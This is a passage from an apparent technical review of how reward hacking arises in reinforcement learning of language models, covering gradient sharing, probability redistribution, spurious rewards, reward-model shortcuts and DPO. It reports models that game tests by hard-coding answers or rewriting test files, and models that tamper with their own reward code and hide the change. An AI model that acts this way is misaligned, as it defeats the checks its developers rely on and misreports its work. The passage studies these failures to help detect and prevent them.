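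Such blatant hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary programs that passed the visible examples but were wrong in general, yet it came to dominate training. A prediction based only on initial frequency would have picked the wrong behaviour, although not all of the ordinary mistakes were exploits and many would have failed in other ways. The ranking of problems comes from the simulator's fitted parameters, so it is weaker evidence than retraining without the top-ranked problems would be.

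Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar effect across tasks. They trained models on the arithmetic game, then gave them HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, with some of the tests visible. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share produced by cheating rose from 3% in the original model to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning. The models mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into their code, whereas in the arithmetic game they had rewritten the test.

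An AI monitor classified solutions as cheats or not, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The effect was in the same direction for all three models. Rewarding a policy for an exploit on one kind of task may therefore make it more likely to produce a different exploit on another kind, even if it has never sampled that exploit there.

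### What planted flaws can show

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers planted either a flaw in the reward or the exploit itself, and each experiment uses its own definition of when exploitation begins.

| Study | Flaw in the reward | Where the exploit came from | Definition of onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Existing weaknesses of real judges | Fine-tuning on planted examples | Five-point rise in accepted wrong answers |
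| Khalifa and colleagues | A test file the model can edit | o4-mini's cheats, or the policy itself | No fixed threshold |
| Deng and colleagues | A deliberate loophole in the tests | The policy itself | Half of rollouts are hacks |
| Prime Intellect | A bonus for a chosen word | The policy itself | Half of outputs contain the word |
| Wang and colleagues | A bonus for a chosen feature | The policy itself | Reward gap and feature frequency both pass thresholds |

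Planting loopholes lets researchers draw causal conclusions. Lyu and colleagues changed how often a policy produced each exploit while leaving the judge alone, and the policy settled on different exploits. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data, and hacking didn't appear. Prime Intellect changed how the task counted towards the reward while keeping the bonus the same, and the hack began at a different point in training. Ordinary training logs could show that these factors correlate with hacking, but several of them usually change at once, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible.

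The onset dates are harder to compare, because an exploit that appears in 10% of outputs might already count as onset in Lyu's study but be far from it in SimHack. All the definitions also depend on visible behaviour, which may lag behind what the model has learned. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) study what a model learns from training on a flawed reward before hacking becomes visible, including how to judge whether an answer is correct and how to predict whether the flawed reward will accept it.

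Seeding also skips the step of working out a complete exploit, which could be the hardest one in practice. Lyu's policy learned complete exploits from examples, and each was a short string it could copy. A real exploit may need a sequence of actions that no example contains, and a policy might learn parts of it separately. The detectors checked for 14 known patterns, so the study would miss any other exploit that a larger model found. Most of the models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and most runs lasted a few hundred steps. Larger models will have different propensities, which these experiments don't measure.

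The studies are even weaker evidence of how common reward hacking is in ordinary training. Researchers who want to study hacking need a setup in which it happens, and they may change the setup until it does. EleutherAI built a collection of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, and still found it harder than expected to get reinforcement learning to produce hacking. Published onset times therefore come largely from setups that researchers chose because hacking occurs in them.

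For the same reason, seeded runs can't explain how a policy first comes to produce an exploit. The best evidence comes from the unseeded runs, in which two of Khalifa's eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The other six didn't, although they had the same task and the same editable test file. The paper suggests that the models' size, architecture and earlier training all play a part, but its experiments don't separate their effects.

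## Workarounds that grow likely without being sampled

A policy gradient can make an exploit more likely even if the policy has never tried it. For example, Khalifa and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat at an arithmetic game and then cheated in a different way on programming exercises. This is possible because all of a language model's outputs depend on the same parameters, so changing them to favour one output changes the probabilities of others.

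### How an update reaches other outputs

Suppose the policy samples an output y with advantage A. The update moves the parameters by ηA∇log π(y), where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. To find the effect on another output, y′, multiply the change in each parameter by how strongly log π(y′) responds to that parameter, and add up the results:

Δ log π(y′) ≈ η A ⟨∇log π(y′), ∇log π(y)⟩.

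The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the products. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small steps. Each rollout in a batch contributes one such term, and y′ can be an answer to a different prompt.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient for y is (2, 1). If the gradient for y′ is (1, 1), the inner product is 3. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an advantage of 2.47 (the value for a single success in a GRPO group of eight), the log-probability of y′ rises by 0.074, which makes y′ about 7.7% more likely. An output with the gradient (1, −2) has an inner product of zero with y, so the update doesn't change its probability. An output with the gradient (−1, 0) becomes about 5% less likely.

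In a real network, the inner product is large when two outputs use the same parameters in similar ways. For example, a program that rewrites a test and one that deletes it both change the test file, and both may start with the same commands. Reinforcing the first program strengthens connections that the second also uses.

The reward for y′ does not appear in the formula. An update on y can raise the probability of an exploit, but the increase is the same whether the exploit would earn full reward or none.

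Because the formula gives a change in the logarithm, each update multiplies the probability of y′. An output with a probability of one in a billion is still extremely rare after a rise of 7.7%. But if the same rise happened at every update, the probability would reach one in 10,000 after 155 updates. At that probability, the output would appear about eight times in a run of 76,800 rollouts. In practice, the inner product changes as the parameters change, so this calculation can't forecast a whole run.

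*TraPO* (2025) derives the formula for GRPO and uses it to argue that training on one question improves answers to similar ones. The proof assumes that the gradients of correct answers to similar questions point in partly the same direction, while those of correct and incorrect answers are perpendicular. An answer counts as correct if it earned the reward, so with a flawed checker the proof would also imply that rewarding a cheat on one question makes cheats on similar questions more likely. The assumption about perpendicular gradients concerns infinitely wide networks, and it seems doubtful for a cheat that shares most of its text with an honest solution.

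Experiments indicate that updates on one output affect others during GRPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalising wrong answers often makes correct answers barely more likely, or even less likely. The formula predicts this when a wrong answer and a correct one have similar gradients, because a negative advantage then lowers the probability of both. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a related formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024) to estimate how training on one prompt changes the response to another. It considers only the first token of the response to keep the calculation manageable.

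### From mild exploits to serious ones

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* lists three ways a model could come to hack a task. It could imitate a hack in its training data, discover one by accident during reinforcement learning, or generalise from hacks it learned on other tasks. Only the third lets the model hack a task without having seen or tried a hack on that task.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues, was an early test of this. The researchers trained a Claude model on a series of environments with increasingly serious exploits. In an early one, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and in a later one by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then tested the model in an environment they never trained it on, where it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. The model changed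 its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also took steps to hide the change. A model without this training never changed its reward in 100,000 trials.

The trained model's rate is about one in 730. The other model never tampered in 100,000 trials, which suggests that its rate was below about three in 100,000. The training therefore probably raised the rate at least 45-fold, without rewarding any tampering. A run of 76,800 rollouts would contain about 105 attempts at the trained model's rate, but two or three at most at the other model's. Generalisation therefore only has to make an exploit frequent enough to turn up in the samples, because ordinary reinforcement can then make it common.

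The behaviour may have been less alarming than the word "tampering" suggests. In a comment on the LessWrong post about *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, a reader who had gone through the samples called most of them fairly benign. The reward file contained a function that always returned −10, which the model correctly recognised as odd. The commenter argued that the model was usually doing its best with a confusing task, not trying to get a higher reward. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that training made the model pursue reward than that it made the model more likely to edit such files.

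In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected over a thousand examples of harmless hacks on short tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. They used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on these examples. The models then hacked in new settings, for example by choosing less knowledgeable graders. In some cases they also behaved badly in ways unrelated to rewards.

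In a discussion of their post *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, the researchers describe a limit to this generalisation. On some questions, the fine-tuned models were worse than the original at avoiding a behaviour when told that the grader would punish it. A model that had learned to maximise its score in general should have avoided the behaviour. These models may have learned something narrower, such as doing more of whatever the grader mentions.

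*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* tests the step from mild to serious exploits more directly. Its 8,993 model-generated tasks vary in how much harm a hack would do and whether anyone is watching. The prompts explain how the reward works, so the model can tell whether a hack could succeed. Human reviewers found that 88% of the hackable tasks worked as intended. After fine-tuning on hacks that did minor harm, the model successfully hacked far more of the tasks where a hack would do serious harm.

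Supervised training on hacks shows that hacks can spread through shared parameters, but the researchers chose and supplied the examples. Hacks that the policy samples itself during reinforcement learning might spread differently. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes experiments that trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b using only reinforcement learning, in a range of coding environments with exploitable rewards. Both models learned to hack and also hacked more in new environments that were built quite differently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But neither model showed much bad behaviour on tests of character, or on any test without a clear or guessable reward.

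Hacking spread widely in that study, but mostly to tasks where the model could see something to score well on. The formula offers a plausible explanation. Outputs in which the model looks for a grader and tries to satisfy it probably share many parameters, and they may share few with answers to a question about values. Nobody measured the gradients, though, so this is a guess. How far hacking spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI found that it differed between GPT-OSS and Qwen on exploits left out of training.

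Beigi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on an exploitable reward strengthened a model's ability to represent that reward before the model openly hacked it. They propose measuring this ability as an early warning. The measurement could detect a rise in risk while the training samples still contain no exploits.

### One step at a time

Suppose an exploit needs three unusual actions, each with an independent probability of one in 1,000. The whole exploit then has a probability of one in a billion, and the chance that it appears in a run of 76,800 rollouts is about one in 13,000. The first action alone would appear about 77 times. If that action earns some reward by itself, training can make it common, and later rollouts can then build on it.

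Rewarding parts of the exploit greatly reduces the number of steps needed to find all of it. With 256 rollouts per step, the complete exploit would take about 3.9 million steps to appear once by chance, but its first action appears about once every four steps. Once rewards have made that action common enough to appear in half the rollouts, the first two actions appear together about once every eight steps. If that pair is also rewarded and becomes equally common, all three actions appear together about once every eight steps.

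The three stages would take about 1,100, 2,100 and 2,100 steps, according to the timing formula from Lyu's experiments on AI judges. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but even if the stages took ten times as long, the stepwise route would still be many times faster than waiting for the whole exploit to appear at once.

The first action has to earn reward, however, and it won't do so as a step toward cheating if a test suite gives credit only for the complete cheat. It can still earn reward by helping with honest work. For example, opening the test file can show a model what format its program should return. If this leads to more correct solutions, training will reinforce opening the file even if no cheating has been rewarded, and more rollouts will then be in a position to edit it.

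Multiplying the three probabilities can also make an exploit look rarer than it is, because actions are rarely independent. A model that has just opened a test file is much more likely to edit it than a model that hasn't. If the second and third actions each have a probability of one in 20 once the previous one has happened, the exploit's probability is one in 400,000 rather than one in a billion.

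Developers sometimes create a series of steps on purpose. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training can't extend a model's abilities to problems that none of its rollouts solve, and proposes training on easier problems first. This order would also help a model learn a difficult exploit if the easier problems had versions of the flaw that were easier to exploit. The series of environments in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* was a curriculum of this kind, except that the researchers rewarded nothing in the last environment.

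### Where lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so when an update makes one output less likely, others must become more likely. An exploit can become more likely this way even if the policy has never sampled it.

Whether penalising failed honest attempts pushes a model towards cheating depends on how common each output is. The table shows this for a policy with four possible outputs and a separate logit for each, so that they affect one another only through the softmax. It gives the change in each probability after a single update that penalises either the most common output or the second most common. The advantage times the learning rate is −0.1 in both cases.

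| Output | Starting probability | Change if training penalises the usual attempt | Change if training penalises the second approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attempt | 90% | −0.2% | +1.6% |
| Second approach | 9% | +1.7% | −15.2% |
| Third approach | 0.9% | +0.9% | −7.1% |
| Exploit | 0.1% | +0.8% | −7.1% |

(The changes are relative to each output's starting probability.)

Penalising the usual attempt makes the exploit slightly more likely, but penalising the second approach makes it less likely, even though the policy did not sample the exploit and the update contained no information about it. In the second case, the usual attempt gains all the probability that the other three outputs lose. In this kind of policy, penalising one output raises another's probability only if their combined probability exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, which here is 0.818.

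*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, most of the probability lost by penalising one of them goes to the others in that group. *SPS* (2026) extends the analysis to whole sequences and finds that penalising unlikely ones concentrates probability on the most likely ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is stronger when the penalised output is less likely. The effect also occurs in DPO, a form of preference training.

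Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, calculate how an update affects tokens that the policy didn't sample. In their simplified model of a single update, correct samples have positive rewards, incorrect samples have negative ones, and unsampled tokens have a reward of zero. If the sum of each sampled token's reward times its probability is negative, the update raises the logit of every unsampled token, but the rise is proportional to the token's own probability. With a sum of −0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the rise before averaging over the samples is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.1, and 0.0000005 for a token with a probability of one in a million.

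Redistribution is therefore more likely to promote a behaviour that is already a common second choice than a rare one. This may have happened early in Wu and Tang's runs, when the updates penalised failed test rewrites and honest attempts took over for a while. A model whose second choice was a working exploit could instead shift towards the exploit if its honest attempts kept failing. In GRPO, some rollouts in the group would still have to score better than the failures.

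*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that a bonus for varied output, by contrast, makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, including completely implausible ones. This would help the policy sample a rare exploit, but it would also produce a great deal of nonsense.

### Training on random rewards

A behaviour can also become common when the reward contains no information about it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

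A large part of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python code, which it couldn't run, followed by its own guess at what the code would print. It got about 61% of these answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Llama and OLMo2 models, which lacked a useful habit like this, mostly didn't improve when trained on random rewards.

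GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the average advantage is zero for every kind of answer. If most of the rewarded answers were correct, most of the penalised ones were too, so the share of correct answers among those rewarded doesn't explain the gain.

Shao and colleagues proposed that the explanation is clipping, the limit in PPO and GRPO on how far one batch can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a rare token reaches it after a tiny rise, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never can, because its probability would have to rise to 1.08. Clipping still limits how far a penalty can lower the likely token's probability. It can therefore favour tokens that were likely to begin with, even when rewards and penalties are equally frequent.

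When the group turned clipping off, or arranged the batches so that it never applied, random rewards no longer reliably produced a gain. But results without clipping varied a lot between random seeds, and some runs improved by chance. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, but the revised abstract, from February 2026, presents clipping as the explanation.

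Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute Shao's explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This difference in size doesn't rule out Shao's explanation, because under random rewards the ordinary part has no consistent direction, and a small push that always points the same way can add up over hundreds of steps. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against the explanation, though both groups found that such runs vary widely.

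Chen and colleagues suggest instead that stronger models lose less from random rewards because they make fewer errors that could be rewarded by accident. They measure the loss as the advantage that correct answers should have received but didn't. For 16 answers of which n are correct, the expected loss is n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, and in every case it equals the whole advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct answers. So on average, random rewards give neither strong nor weak models any signal in favour of correct answers. The calculation helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why they improve.

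Memorisation is another possible explanation for the gains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5's pretraining data probably included common test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, they found steady improvement only with accurate rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the gains to memorised shortcuts that training activates. But in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report gains from random rewards on synthetic problems, which the model can't have memorised.

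One of Mao's experiments comes close to testing the shared-parameter formula. The researchers took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more specialised data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. With answers from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. In each comparison, the outputs and advantages in the formula were identical for both versions, so the difference must come from the models themselves, including how their gradients overlap.

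In another experiment, the group replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. There was no problem to solve, so no rollout could be a correct solution. The best of 32 runs still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never went above 23%. The best run was chosen afterwards, so it is weak evidence of how a typical run would perform, but it shows that a model can become much better at a task without ever sampling a success.

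The Qwen result matters for exploits because it shows that a rise in a behavior's frequency doesn't prove that the reward caused it. The result isn't itself an example of a workaround growing likely without being sampled, because the policy was already writing code in most of its answers. Similarly, if a model often edits tests before training, clipping or chance could make it do so more often, even under a checker that never accepts the edits. A control run with random rewards would help separate these effects from the effect of the reward, and the conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a routine check.

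### Does reinforcement learning produce anything new?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a language model new abilities or only make existing behaviour more frequent. If it only makes existing behaviour more frequent, developers could in principle sample the model enough times before training to find every exploit it might learn.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Training improved the success rate on a single attempt, but with many attempts the original models could solve problems that the trained ones could not. The researchers conclude that the original models already had all the trained models' ways of reasoning.

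The *ProRL* paper, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), argues that much longer training can produce strategies that the original model doesn't show even in extensive sampling. The gains from this training levelled off after about 3,000 steps. The later *BroRL* continued from that point with 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16, and reports that the model began to improve again. We would expect this if the plateau came partly from successes too rare to appear in 16 rollouts.

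The 2026 replies partly reconcile these results. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* accepts that standard training mostly reweights what the model already does, but claims that a curriculum can expand what it can do. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain on a single attempt comes with a loss when the model has many attempts. Its proofs treat the policy as a mixture of fixed strategies and let training change only how often each is used. This assumption rules out new strategies, so the proofs don't show whether one would arise in a real network.

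Part of the disagreement is about terminology. A softmax gives every possible string of tokens a nonzero probability, so strictly speaking, training only changes these probabilities. The useful question is how improbable a behaviour can be at the start of training and still become common.

Pass@k can miss very rare behaviour. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 256 is about 23%. If it succeeds once in a million, the chance is less than 0.03%, and most experiments would record a failure. A large training run could still sample that behaviour several times and reinforce it. Sampling a model to look for exploits in advance has the same limit. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* found no tampering in 100,000 trials of the model without special training, but the behaviour appeared after training on milder exploits.

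A model's starting success rate also doesn't show how easily training can improve it. Mao and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo that both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same training with accurate rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other. Two models that attempt an exploit equally often may differ just as much in how quickly training makes it common, and measuring only how often they attempt it would miss this difference.

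### What still requires a sample

Direct reinforcement of an exploit needs a sample of it. A rise in the exploit's probability doesn't.

The reward for a complete exploit can affect training only after the policy has produced that exploit. Two training runs could have the same starting model, the same random choices, and checkers that differ only in that one gives full marks for a particular complete exploit and the other gives it nothing. Every reward, and so every update, would be the same in both runs until a rollout contained that exploit. Before then, generalisation from milder exploits, rewards for the first steps and redistribution may make the exploit a thousand times more likely, but it remains equally likely in both runs.

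This holds for any method that uses the reward only to score sampled outputs. It fails if derivatives pass through the reward, as they do for some image generators, or through a learned model of the reward that has information about outputs the policy hasn't tried.

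## Preference training as the mixed case

For many tasks, such as writing clear summaries or polite refusals, no program can check the answer, so developers collect comparisons between answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on these comparisons, then trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The reward model can pick up a flaw through supervised gradient descent before any policy has exploited it, but the policy still has to sample an answer that benefits from the flaw.

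### How a reward model learns to favour length

The usual method assumes that a judge's chance of preferring answer w to answer l depends on the difference between their scores, r(w) and r(l). When the judge preferred w, the loss is

−log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u).

Every step from the reward model's parameters to this loss has a derivative, so the reward model can learn to rely on an accidental cue, as the simple model with the leaked input z did.

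Suppose the score is aq + bn, where q measures quality, n is length in hundreds of words, and a and b start at 0. Among equally good answers that differ by 100 words, judges prefer the longer one 60% of the time. On these pairs, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is initially −0.5 when the judge chose the longer answer and +0.5 when the judge chose the shorter one. The average is −0.1, so gradient descent raises b. If nothing else affects b, it settles at about 0.41, where the model correctly predicts a 60% preference for the longer answer.

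The reward model's prediction goes wrong outside the data. When two equally good answers differ by 1,000 words, the longer one scores about 4.1 higher, so the model predicts that judges would choose it 98% of the time, even though no judge compared such answers. The model has turned a slight preference for length into a near-certainty, and a policy that samples very long answers can get high rewards for them.

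Real preference data contains many cues like this. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident wording and template-like phrases among the shortcuts that reward models learn. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for surface cues in RewardBench 2, a set of human preferences for testing reward models. In the part about safety, apologetic refusals predicted the label with an odds ratio of 161. In another part, nine of the ten strongest cues for a rejected answer concerned length or formatting rather than particular words. In the part about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate cues was significant. The search did not involve a reward model, so it does not show which of the available shortcuts models use.

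The shortcut a reward model learns also depends on the data. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models often favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful. But in mathematical reasoning, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models markedly preferred shorter ones. The same paper added a flattering opening to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If the openings were placed independently, a reward model could identify the preferred answer 80% of the time by choosing the one with the opening when only one had it and guessing otherwise.

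### What the policy still has to do

Although the reward model is a neural network, no derivatives pass through it to the policy, because an answer consists of discrete tokens. If the policy never writes a very long answer, the reward model's error in scoring such answers does not directly affect the policy.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what happens when developers correct one shortcut. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on an existing reward model's scores, minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs of 600 steps. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels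 from before training, so the penalty evidently caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler possibility is that hedges and explanations add length, so a policy rewarded for every token it leaves out may drop them even if the reward model doesn't score confident answers higher. Either way, the new behaviour came from answers that the policy sampled, because the penalty could only change how those answers scored.

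Lamparth and colleagues' argument about testing holds under both explanations. Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training moves the policy towards answers that may be rare in that set. They prove that no score on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces the old bias with another, even if the tester knows the true reward. They examined 30 published corrections and found that none came with the evidence needed to distinguish the two. They recommend testing a correction by optimising against the corrected reward model, through policy training or best-of-n sampling.

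### Search without a gradient

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. This process changes no parameters, so it is a useful control for separating the effects of search from those of gradient descent on the policy.

Suppose a model produces an exploit once in 1,000 answers, and the reward model ranks it above every honest answer. A program that samples several answers and returns the highest-ranked one will return the exploit 1.6% of the time with 16 samples, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. Picking the best of n samples can make an answer at most n times as likely, and it leaves the model unchanged for the next prompt. Training on the scores has no such limit, because each update can make the exploit more common in the next batch.

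Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n with PPO. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of them. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the gold score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

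The two curves have different shapes. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for PPO it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, then found that it also predicted the results with up to 60,000.

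PPO moved much further from the original model for a given gain, partly because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although PPO began with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak in the gold score. Choosing from enough answers using a flawed score was therefore sufficient to exploit the proxy's errors, even without gradient descent changing the policy.

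Random error in the proxy is probably not the whole explanation. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise of equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy score would be a real improvement on average, so the gold score would never fall. Because it did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise has some other distribution or that there is another kind of error. A reward model that overrates extreme length would make this other kind of error, because its mistakes get larger as the answers get longer.

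In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach.

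This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula for that proxy is uncertain. In the accompanying theory, if every answer is relevant to every prompt, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 37%.

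Aouad and colleagues also reweighted the stored answers as an ideal reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty would, and found the same pattern. They did not train a policy, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when updates change what the policy samples.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines reward hacking as occurring when, past some point, stronger selection lowers the true reward while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by making the selection more pessimistic without changing the reward model.

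Best-of-n is only a partial control, because gradient descent still trained the reward model. If the reward model overrates long answers, it learned that error through gradient descent, even though sampling found the long answer that got the inflated score.

### Training directly on pairs

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the usual objective of RLHF, which is to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The reference model is normally the policy as it was before preference training. The policy that maximises this objective is

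π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))).

The policy now takes the place of the reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer, r̂(y), is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

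β σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)) [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)].

The bracketed terms are the same kind a policy gradient uses. One raises the probability of the preferred answer, and the other lowers the probability of the rejected one. The factor in front is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. But DPO takes both answers from a stored dataset, so the policy samples nothing during training and nobody scores its current answers.

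A shortcut in the comparisons can therefore change the policy directly. If preferred answers are usually longer, the gradient can strengthen features that lengthen answers, even if the policy has never written a very long answer and earned a reward for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this in models trained to summarise Reddit posts. An answer's length predicted its implicit reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and also when a tighter KL limit left the policy less room to change.

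Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, using three model sizes and seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries, which generally improved and then got worse as the policy moved away from the reference model. Where the KL limit was loose, quality often peaked after a quarter of the training data. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline. So training on fixed pairs can lead to over-optimisation, much like RLHF does, without a policy searching for high scores.

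### An answer that nobody judged

The DPO loss depends on only two answers per prompt, so it doesn't directly constrain the others. Suppose a policy has three answers, with a separate logit for each. The preferred answer has a probability of 0.10, the rejected answer 0.60, and a third answer, which is not in the data, 0.30.

For this policy, the DPO gradient raises the first logit, lowers the second by the same amount and leaves the third alone. If training raises the first by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5, the unnormalised weights become

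0.10 × e^0.5 = 0.165,
0.60 × e^−0.5 = 0.364,
0.30.

They add up to 0.829. Dividing by that total gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Rejected | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Absent from the data | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The absent answer gained probability although the policy never generated it and no judge rated it. With β at 0.1, the loss fell from 0.693 to 0.644. The loss contains no term for the absent answer, so it would have fallen just as much if that answer had been excellent or dangerous.

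If the preferred answer had started at a probability of 0.60 and the rejected one at 0.10, the same change would have lowered the absent answer from 0.30 to 0.22. With small steps, absent answers gain only if the rejected answer is more likely than the preferred one. Even in the original example, the absent answer peaks at about 0.38 as training continues and then falls, because the preferred answer takes over. Lasting drift requires an additional cause, such as parameters that several answers share.

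The probability of every answer outside the pair grows by the same factor, here about 1.21, so a common alternative again gains far more probability than a rare exploit. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly shows in a theorem that DPO can move probability to an answer outside the pair, particularly one that was already very likely.

### Evidence that probability drifts

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues found large shifts even when they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. They call the effect likelihood displacement: the preferred answer becomes less likely even as the loss falls. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred word, then trained it with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times.

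Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and made other words more likely, including "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and made "No" and "Never" more likely.

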